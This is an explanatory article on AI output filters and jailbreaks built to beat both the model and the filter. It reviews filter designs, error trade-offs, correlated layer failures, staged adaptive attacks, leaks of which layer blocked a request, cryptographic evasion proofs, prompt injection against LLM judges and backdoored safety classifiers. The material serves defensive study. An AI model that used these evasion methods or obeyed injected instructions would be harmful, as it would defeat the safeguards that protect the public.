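# Jailbreaks that attack the output filter as well as the model

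## What an output filter is and why some jailbreaks attack it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training has never stopped all jailbreaks, so many AI services add an output filter, a second system that reads the model's answer and can block it. The model that writes the answer is the generator. Vendors and researchers often use the broader term "guardrail", which also covers checks on user input.

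Output filters are now ordinary commercial products. Amazon sells one with adjustable harm categories and thresholds as part of its Bedrock platform, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that work on a model while it runs. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers can call before or after generation. Google's Vertex AI gives customers five threshold settings for each of four categories (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material), plus fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data.

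### One request from start to finish

When a user sends a request to a protected service, an input filter usually reads it first and can reject it. If the request passes, the generator writes an answer, which may be a refusal. The output filter reads that answer, and the service then either releases it or withholds it, usually showing a stock refusal in its place. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model instead takes over the request when a filter fires, as the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains.

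*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts how many requests end at each of these points, using a filter called Jev. Without Jev, the generator answered 349 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and 178 of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones in similar wording. With Jev checking the inputs, it answered 2 of the AdvBench requests and 15 of the unsafe XSTest prompts. Jev also rejected 24 harmless XSTest prompts, while the generator alone refused three. Almost none of these requests are disguised, so the counts measure how a filter handles plain misuse and are little evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

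In another configuration from the same study, Jev read the generator's answer only if the request had received a middling score at the input. This saves computation, but it lets an attacker bypass the output filter with a request that looks harmless enough.

### Kinds of filter

The simplest output filter is a keyword rule, which blocks any answer containing a listed word or pattern. It takes almost no compute, but it misses paraphrases and blocks harmless mentions. Most serious filters are language models. A fine-tuned classifier is a model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on labelled examples solely to score text for harmfulness. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the answer and written instructions for judging it. A judge is quicker to set up than a fine-tuned classifier, since developers can change the policy by editing the instructions.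 An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the answering model's activations (the numbers that model computes as it writes) instead of its text.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the two language-model approaches. They built three LLM judges on Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one with only instructions, one that reasoned before answering, and one with 32 worked examples. All three let through more jailbreaks than a pair of fine-tuned classifiers built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges also refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

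What the filter reads also affects how much computation it needs. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from the Claude.ai chat service, the average input was about 19,300 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and the average answer about 600. A filter that reads only answers therefore has much less text to process. This is one attraction of the design, though it later turned out to have a serious blind spot.

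### The threshold and the two errors

Most filters return a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the service blocks the answer when $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Two kinds of mistake follow:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}}, \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{harmful cases missed}}{\text{all harmful cases}}.$$

Lowering $\tau$ reduces the second rate and raises the first. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) illustrates this trade-off with two extreme cases: a filter that blocks everything, and so misses nothing harmful, and a filter that passes everything, and so blocks nothing harmless. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing about a filter when the vendor quotes only one of the rates.

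Even a false positive rate of 0.38% would wrongly block 38,000 exchanges a day on a service that handles ten million harmless ones. Developers therefore tend to limit the false positive rate first, then detect as many jailbreaks as they can within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. These included an increase in false positives of at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries.

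Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting the model's cybersecurity classifiers with a "safety margin", so that they fire even on requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions on average. Later that month, it trained a new classifier against one reported bypass. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

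A developer can avoid the trade-off only by making the classifier better at telling the two kinds of text apart. Anthropic's August 2026 update to the biology filters was partly an attempt to do this. The company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it, and cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally flags harmful content. But the announcement doesn't include a figure for how much harmful content the classifier misses, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

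The attack success rate is easy to confuse with the false negative rate. It is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden content, so it depends on the generator as well as the filter. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, the generator refuses 60, and the filter blocks 36 of the 40 harmful answers that remain. The filter's false negative rate is 10% (4 of 40), but the attack success rate is 4% (4 of 100). A filter can look strong in a published test because the generator refused most of the attempts.

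### Judging text while the user reads it

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing it as the generator writes it. This causes a problem for a filter that reads the whole answer before deciding. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes two options. The service can hold the answer back until the filter has finished, which makes the user wait, or it can show text before the filter has decided, which opens an exposure window in which harmful content may already be on the screen.

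Designers can choose how often the filter runs: once at the end of an answer, after every token, or at some interval in between. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs it after every sentence. The system holds new text in a hidden buffer and shows each sentence only after it passes the filter. The generator writes the next sentence while the filter checks the current one. The system caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, and it flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point.

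A streaming filter checks each answer many times, and one wrong flag is enough to cut off a harmless reply. WildGuard-7B, an open classifier designed for complete answers, had an F1 score of 95.4 out of 100 on whole responses from Yu and colleagues' dataset (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught). But when it was run sentence by sentence on the same dataset, it flagged 45.15% of the safe answers. Anyone buying a filter for a streaming product should ask for its error rates in streaming use.

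Kavumba and colleagues try to make the filter intervene earlier by training it to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, instead of whether the text so far is already harmful. On 813 unsafe answers, their largest model intervened by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, intervened later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. But in 91% of those answers, the first sentence was already harmful, so the test provides little evidence about answers that start innocently and turn harmful much later.

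### A worked example: Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, combined all these parts. The figures below are historical, and Anthropic has since replaced the design, but few filters are as fully documented in public.

The system had an input classifier and an output classifier, both built from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version permitted explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write requests covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They removed accidental refusals and created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting the existing ones in the style of known jailbreaks. Another language model generated new attacks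 to add to the training data. They also added a large pool of harmless text to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. When the policy changes, the developer edits the list and repeats the process.

The output classifier scored the answer after every token. At each point it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, given only the part written so far, and the service stopped the stream as soon as a score passed the threshold. During training, the researchers gradually switched from using each token's own score to using the highest score so far:

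$$p(\text{harmful} \mid t_{1:k}) = \max_{j \le k} \sigma(z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the classifier's raw output at token $j$ and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The running maximum matches what happens in use, where one high score ends the answer and later low scores cannot revive it.

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a main automated test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, some of them designed to get around classifiers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. In 5,681 of the attempts, the prompts used attack types and text transformations that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the test also measured how well the classifiers handled unfamiliar attacks.

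The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, where harmless users are most likely to encounter the filter.

Streaming weakened the protection somewhat because a user could see part of an answer before the output classifier blocked it. When Sharma and colleagues reviewed the blocked answers, they found that harmful information had already gone out in 1.17% of all jailbreak attempts.

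In a test of an earlier prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. None got full answers to all ten target questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for deployment. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it resulted from a bug in the surrounding service, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

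The prototype also gives a rough idea of how much each filter contributed. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was about 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past refusal training and the input classifier.

Then Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. No single text transformation had obtained answers to all ten questions in the automated test, but people can adapt their attacks. An adaptive attack is one that someone has designed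 or adjusted against a specific defense, and testing with a fixed set of prompts cannot show how well a filter will resist it. Anthropic fairly points out that the demo favored attackers, because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which refused 0.05% of production queries and needed about 3.5% of the extra computing that a 2025-style system needs. It uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it.

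### Two targets, one input

An ordinary jailbreak has one target. The attacker writes an input $P$, the generator returns an answer $R$, and the attack has worked if $R$ contains the forbidden content. If an output filter then reads $R$ in plain language, it has a good chance of catching it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these defenses, state what changes once the filter is there. Success now requires two things of the same answer:

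$$\text{Filter}(R) = \text{allow} \quad \text{and} \quad R \text{ is harmful}.$$

A two-target attack is a jailbreak that uses a single input both to make the model give a harmful answer and to get that answer past the output filter. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) introduced such an attack against guard models, which are language models that check another model's answers, and showed that it could work even without access to the guard.

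In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker writes directly to the system under attack. An output filter that reads only answers sees just the generator's text, so the attacker can influence the filter only through what they get the generator to write. This helps the defender, because every trick aimed at the filter has to pass through the generator intact, and the forbidden content must still be useful at the end. But a generator that follows detailed requests about how to write also gives the attacker an effective way to shape the text the filter reads. If the service also has an input filter, the attack has to get past that too.

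Two-target attacks exploit three weaknesses in the filter. First, the filter may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to check. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows text it should treat as data. Second, the filter may be unable to interpret the answer because it is written in a form that only the user can decode. Third, the filter may miss harmful content that falls outside the text it reviews or is split into pieces that look harmless individually. Anthropic's list of the most successful strategies in the 2025 demo includes prompt injection and several ways of producing text that the output classifier could not interpret.

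## How much protection a filter can add

An attack on a filtered service has to beat both the generator and the filter, so its chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{generator fails}) \times P(\text{filter fails} \mid \text{generator fails}).$$

The generator fails when it writes the harmful answer, and the filter fails when it lets that answer through. The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the filter's miss rate on answers that jailbreaks have produced.

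Suppose a jailbreak method gets a harmful answer from the generator in 2% of attempts, and the filter misses 5% of those answers. The overall success rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, compared with 50 without the filter. Suppose the attacker then finds a trick that fools both layers, so the filter misses half of the harmful answers. The success rate rises to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the average falls to 100 tries. The filter now only doubles the number of tries the attacker needs, instead of multiplying it by 20.

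These averages cover only the search for a first success. If the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, later questions may take only a try or two each.

A vendor's published false negative rate is usually a poor estimate of the second term, because it is often measured on harmful text that wasn't written to fool the filter. A more realistic figure comes from Anthropic's 2025 prototype, whose output classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that reached it when people were trying to beat the whole system.

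### Layers that fail together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, hoping that their bugs will differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, reports that when the researchers Knight and Leveson tested this idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This happened because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Programs written by different language models show the same pattern. When five such programs decided each result by majority vote, reliability rose less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

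For two filters that read the same text, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. The standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much each filter's result varies from case to case. When $\rho$ is zero, the joint miss rate is $p_1 p_2$. With miss rates of 2% and 5%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.1% to about 1%.

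Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect in filters for AI agents, which check each action an agent proposes before it runs. The test set of 1,119 actions included 560 that the filters should have blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. A layer of 174 fixed text rules missed more than either judge, at 13.4%. Yet the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

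Yang then tried adding a fourth layer to stacks of three judges. Over the four possible trios, the rule layer made 86 catches that the judges had missed, and a fourth judge made 22. (These totals count an action as missed if a layer only referred it to a human. If referrals count as catches, the totals are 31 and 21.) Yang also added rules for cloud services to the rule layer. The new rules cut the layer's own miss rate by 20%, but caught nothing that a trio of judges had missed. So a buyer should judge a second filter by what it catches among the cases the first one misses, rather than by its accuracy on its own.

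Yang's test did not include attacks adapted to the filters. The rules made different mistakes from the judges, but that doesn't mean they would stop someone trying to evade them. Fixed rules are brittle. The rule layer missed 52.9% on one unfamiliar set of actions, and an attacker who knows the rules can write attacks that avoid triggering them.

The judges may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for any filter, rather than because the judges share a flaw. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains ranged from 32% to 62%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also had trouble separating the two causes when they attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak refusal training. Pairs of safeguards appeared to fail on the same harmful requests, but two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely, because some requests are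 easier to get answered than others.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn that "fail together" can mean three different things:

- The same harmful requests get past both layers, when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each layer.
- Both layers fail on the same prompt. This is the case the formula describes.
- An attack on the assembled system succeeds.

Testing layers separately can overstate how much protection they provide together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a six-layer system as a whole, 57% of attempts succeeded, although the combined results for the separate layers predicted 47%. The best single layer allowed 65%, so adding the other five reduced the success rate by only about seven percentage points.

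That system left out the strongest safeguard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks both prompts and answers. On its own, the guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. Stacking safeguards can also lead to more refusals of harmless prompts. The complete seven-layer system refused 83 of 100, while the unprotected model refused 8.

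These results are for small models and particular combinations, and they don't give a correlation that a designer could use for a generator and its output filter. There is some reason to expect a positive correlation. Developers often build the filter from the generator's model family, as Anthropic did in 2025. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research showing that models' errors became more alike as the models grew more capable, and that LLM judges favored models similar to themselves.

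### How filters do against existing attacks

Most jailbreak research has measured success against the generator alone. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested generators with filters around them. They ran ten published jailbreak methods against seven generators (five open models and two versions of GPT-4) and checked the results with six filters. Their test set had 417 harmful prompts in ten categories, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic.

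The main measure was the pass rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the filter flagged neither the jailbreak prompt nor the answer. The last column below gives the pass rate for one jailbreak method on the open model Mistral-7B. Without a filter, that method succeeded 98% of the time. The other two columns show how the filters handled ordinary prompts with no jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreak pass rate |
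|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 55% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 11% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% |

LlamaGuard is a classifier fine-tuned to detect harmful content, and PromptGuard and InjecGuard are classifiers trained to detect malicious prompts. GradSafe examines how a model's gradients (the signals used to adjust it in training) respond to a prompt, so it cannot check answers. o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model, used here as an LLM judge.

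Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tested can be detected by at least one filter, but on its own this makes the filters sound better than they are. PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt in the comparison, so its detections don't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A service also can't know in advance which filter will catch a given attack, and running all six would combine their false positives.

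LlamaGuard blocked most attempts in the example above and flagged 6% of harmless prompts. With o3 as the filter, no method had a pass rate above 9% on any generator, but o3 took more than 250 times as long as LlamaGuard and cost about one cent per exchange. It also flagged 14% of harmless prompts, though it would probably flag fewer in ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmless prompts on sensitive topics.

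o3 did much of its filtering on the prompt, so its low pass rates are weak evidence of how it would perform as an output filter that could read only the answer. The pass rate also includes prompts that the generator refused, so it isn't an attack success rate.

Xin and colleagues report a hint that model and filter failures are correlated. The two Llama models resisted most of the jailbreaks better than the other open models, but when a jailbreak succeeded against them, the prompt and answer tended to be harder for filters to detect. If this holds more widely, improving the generator's refusal training will raise the filter's miss rate on the attacks that remain. A developer who multiplies the generator's new failure rate by the filter's old miss rate would then overestimate the benefit of that training.

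### What changes when the attacker adapts

Xin and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test with Mistral-7B and OpenAI's moderation service. A standard jailbreak method succeeded against the pair 28.4% of the time. When the method also took the filter's verdicts into account, it succeeded 88.3% of the time. Without any filter, the success rate was 97.6%.

If the generator failed 97.6% of the time in every case, the filter missed about 29% of harmful answers under the standard attack and 90% under the adapted one. Xin and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that filters increase the effort needed for jailbreaking. They do, but the increase in this test was small, from an average of 2.0 rounds per attack to 3.4.

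In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and the UK government's AI Security Institute studied the same question. They put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open model. On a set of questions about dangerous weapons, the best version of this pipeline stopped all three existing attacks they tried. But a staged attack that dealt with the layers one at a time succeeded on most of those questions.

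The filters could refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services would accept, which gave the defenders a large advantage. But the filters lacked the extensive training data behind systems such as Constitutional Classifiers, and commercial services probably use larger models, as the team notes in a shorter account, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025). The result therefore doesn't give a failure rate for any commercial service.

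The results of the two studies agree, although their headline findings seem to conflict. In both, filters stopped many attacks designed without a filter in mind, but did much worse against attacks that took the filter into account. The first result is still useful in practice, because many people who misuse a service will copy a published jailbreak and give up when it fails. A filter can stop most of them even if a skilled attacker would eventually get through. But a developer who worries about a few determined people has to estimate the second term of the formula with adaptive attacks.

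### Why a service should hide which layer blocked a request

The staged attack relied on knowing which layer had stopped each failed attempt. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker learns nothing from a try that beats only one layer. Given the numbers from the start of this section, the attacker then needs 1,000 tries on average to beat both.

Suppose instead that the service reveals which layer blocked each request. A block by the output filter then confirms that the generator has given a harmful answer, which takes 50 tries on average. If the attacker can keep what worked and concentrate on the filter, that takes another 20. The expected tries now add instead of multiplying:

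$$\frac{1}{0.02 \times 0.05} = 1{,}000, \qquad \frac{1}{0.02} + \frac{1}{0.05} = 70.$$

Seventy tries is the attacker's best case, because it assumes that a solution for one layer keeps working while the attacker changes something else. McKenzie and colleagues found that the parts of an attack sometimes interfere with each other. Even so, the attacker could lose several hundred tries to this interference and still come out ahead.

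Services differ in how easily an attacker can test the layers separately. The defender is worst off when an attacker can run the filter directly, perhaps because the company also sells it as a moderation service. More often, the attacker can query only the whole system, but the wording or timing of a refusal shows which layer produced it. The defender is safest when the attacker learns only that the request failed. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this is hard to achieve, since even well-studied encryption systems have leaked secrets through their response times.

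They first recommend making all refusals look alike. A fixed warning from the filter is easy to distinguish from a refusal the generator writes, so the service could have the generator write both. They also advise running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the request, so that a quick refusal doesn't reveal that the input filter blocked it. If the input filter blocks 1% of requests, running the generator on those as well adds only about 1% to its workload.

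Timing is harder to hide in a cascade, which sends only suspicious cases from a lightweight filter to one that uses more compute. The extra delay can reveal that the first filter has flagged something. Running the second filter on everything would remove this clue, but it would also lose most of the compute savings. The service could instead delay all its responses to match, which would make ordinary users wait longer. Streaming creates a similar problem, since an answer that stops mid-sentence is an obvious sign of an output filter.

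Even if the layer is hidden, an attacker can develop an attack on a similar system and then try it on the real one. McKenzie and colleagues found that this sometimes worked. They therefore recommend keeping the production filter and closely related models out of open releases and public moderation services. They also suggest making the filter unlike any publicly available model, for example by training it on private data or starting from an unreleased model.

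Commercial services have reasons to reveal more than this advice allows. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues noted that Claude Opus 4's responses disclosed which component had blocked a request. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the programming interface returns a "refusal" code from Claude 4 onward when a streaming classifier stops an answer. The response also includes a category and an explanation. Developers can use this signal to retry the request on another model or tell a customer what went wrong, but attackers can use it to work out which layer blocked them. A service could give detailed reasons only to vetted customers, though the filter's protection would then depend on how well the vetting kept attackers out.

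### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better engineering can raise the number of tries an attacker needs. Two theoretical papers conclude that no amount of engineering could make a filter catch everything, but their results hold only under certain conditions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge text by its meaning, starting with programs. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore cannot correctly decide, for every program a generator might write, whether running it would do harm. The theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real computers, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the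 problem is hard in practice too.

Their main theorem applies to answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The generator can apply any reversible transformation the user describes to its answer.
- The filter sees only the transformed answer and doesn't know which transformations the user can undo.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any version of it that the user can turn back into the original.

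Under these assumptions, a filter must either forbid every answer or allow every answer. Suppose it allows some text $a$ and forbids some text $b$. Some reversible transformation $g$ satisfies $g(b) = a$. The generator might have produced $a$ by applying $g$ to $b$, and a user who knows how to reverse $g$ could then recover $b$. So the filter should have forbidden $a$ too. The same argument works for every permitted text.

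The proof allows $g$ to be any reversible transformation, including one that somebody could construct only if they already had the forbidden text. A user who had that $g$ would not need the generator. Glukhov and colleagues recognize that a real attacker would need a general-purpose transformation chosen in advance, such as encryption. The generator would also have to apply it accurately, and disguising an answer can make the answer itself worse.

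Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. This can work even if the filter classifies every piece correctly, because a filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect what the pieces are for. But the user must already know which pieces to request and how they fit together, which for some kinds of harm is most of the difficulty.

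In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to study filters with limited computing power. Their main theorem concerns input filters that run much faster than the generator. For any large and varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a generator and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The theorem allows the filter's designer to query the generator during training, but it assumes that the filter can't use the generator's internal workings.

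The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The version Ball and colleagues use asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

the remainder when a huge power of $r$ is divided by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Whoever knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The proof sets $t$ so that the generator has time to finish but the filter doesn't.

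The puzzle's solution is the key to an encrypted harmful request. Ball and colleagues show how to hide the puzzle and the request in the random choices used to produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, but the generator recovers the request and carries it out. Two further theorems cover generators that share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key of their own. In both cases, even input filters with far more computing power fail.

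A separate theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the generator, as long as they can't break the cryptography. How harmful an answer is depends on an external measure that neither the generator nor the filter can consult, which represents what happens when somebody acts on the answer. For any generator, Ball and colleagues construct a second one whose answers count as harmful by such a measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first generator's answers. Their informal example is a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

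### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that evasion is possible under their assumptions, but not how many tries or how much skill it would take on a real service. They are consistent with a filter that misses 5% of harmful answers and with one that misses 95%. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". This follows from their results as a claim about guarantees for every possible generator, but the results don't show that a filter adds little protection to an ordinary one.

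The generator in Ball and colleagues' main proof has a special routine for finding and opening hidden puzzles. They accept that this is contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn into real ones. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This example is a good reason to watch for puzzle-opening behavior in new models, but it doesn't show that current models have it.

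The theorem about weak input filters still allows an output filter to help. A disguised request may get past the input filter, but the output filter can check the answer if the generator writes it plainly. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harmful answers are easy to recognize. Their result on output filters covers cases where nobody can readily judge the harm from the text. It applies better to subtle plans with bad consequences than to clear instructions a jailbreaker wants, because the cryptography that hides content from the filter would also hide it from an ordinary user.

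Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover filters that see the user's input as well as the answer, and that they didn't consider methods that use the generator's internal representations. An exchange classifier can see a request to transform the answer, and an activation probe reads some of the computation behind that answer. Neither guarantees protection, and both can miss a harmful project that a user has split across separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

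An exchange classifier reads the user's input as well as the answer, which gives it more of the information it needs to recognize a disguised answer, but its mistakes may overlap more with the input filter's. McKenzie and colleagues gave their output filter only the answer because text that had fooled the input filter might also fool a second filter that read it directly.

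## Stopping the reviewed text from instructing the reviewer

An attacker can get the generator to include instructions for the filter in its answer. If the filter is an LLM judge and follows them, it returns the verdict the attacker wants, and the service releases the answer.

Judges are open to this because of how they receive their work. The service joins the developer's instructions, often with a few worked examples, to the text under review and gives the model the result as one sequence of tokens. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the field, write the choice of verdict as

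$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} f_M(y, x, C).$$

Here $C$ is the developer's instructions and examples, $x$ is the text under review, $Y$ is the set of possible verdicts, and $f_M$ is the score the model assigns to a verdict given $x$ and $C$. Both $x$ and $C$ reach the model as the same kind of token, so it has to infer from context which sentences set the policy and which are only material to judge. A sentence in $x$ that resembles part of the policy can change the verdict just as a sentence in $C$ can. This weakness comes from the same ability that lets developers set a judge's policy in plain words.

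*Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) reports that prompt injection bypassed OpenAI's Guardrails framework when the judge was the same type of model as the generator. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype containing text meant to sway AI analysis tools, though the attempt failed against the models the company tested.

### What training a classifier changes

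A classifier trained to return only a score has no policy text in its input for an attacker to imitate, and it writes no explanation that could lead it to the wrong conclusion. If its training data include harmful answers that contain requests for a lenient verdict, all labelled harmful, it can learn that such requests don't make an answer safe. But its score still depends on every token in its input, so an attacker may find wording that lowers the score without giving the classifier any instructions.

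Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that shows how much training can help. General-purpose models asked to check submitted answers accepted up to 80% of submissions that contained no solution. The researchers traced this to the models' tendency to solve the question themselves instead of examining the submission. After they trained dedicated checkers on similar empty answers labelled as wrong, the error rate fell to nearly zero. The experiment tested a weakness that the researchers already knew about and had included in the training data.

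Training also creates vulnerabilities. In another experiment in the survey, researchers who controlled part of a safety classifier's training data planted a hidden trigger, and the classifier then passed more than 80% of toxic text containing the trigger. ShieldLM, a model trained to moderate answers, flagged 71.9% of one set of jailbroken answers, but only 3.5% when an attack changed how the words split into tokens.

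Small classifiers trained to detect prompt injection can learn to recognize the surface features of an injection rather than its purpose. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of injections hidden in legal contracts, cites an audit of training data that reached this conclusion about one detector. Contracts are hard to screen because they contain many commands and overriding clauses that have nothing to do with AI. The study found that prompted language models worked well as guards on these documents. It also tested a cascade in which a small model screens each contract and a frontier model rechecks whatever the small one flags. The recheck reduces false alarms, but an injection in the contract might steer the frontier model into clearing a document that the small model had correctly flagged.

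Prompted filters can also beat trained ones on ordinary jailbreaks. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built *GuardrailAgent*, a filter made of prompted copies of GPT-4.1-mini that compare prompts and answers with a growing library of known attacks. With the older open model ChatGLM3-6B as the generator, it caught 93.9% of jailbreaks, while the trained classifier Llama Guard 4 caught 72.0%. The library came from widely used jailbreak datasets, so some of this lead may reflect familiarity with the attacks. Those jailbreaks targeted the generator, and a filter that recognizes them well can still follow an instruction addressed to the filter itself.

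### How often judges give way

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and selected 45, of which only eight study attacks on judges. The success rates in those eight are high. One automated method changed the verdicts of four open models in 89% to 99% of cases, averaged by model and test set. Attacks developed on an open Llama model worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4, so keeping a judge private would not have protected it. Another team tried 15 attack methods on 12 models and found judges easier to mislead about translations than about mathematics or logic.

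*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison by model. Maloyan tested each of five judges on 200 prompts, 50 from each of four tasks such as code review and comparing chatbot answers. A simple attack injected a plain instruction, and an adaptive attack revised its text over up to 1,000 queries to the judge.

| Judge | Simple attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
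|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of between six and seven percentage points. Size gave little protection within the Gemma family, where the 27-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the 4-billion one under the adaptive attack.

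All five judges are built on old models. The measurements also predate the thesis, since Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the same headline figure to a 2025 paper. These numbers therefore don't measure how often a judge built on a current model would fail.

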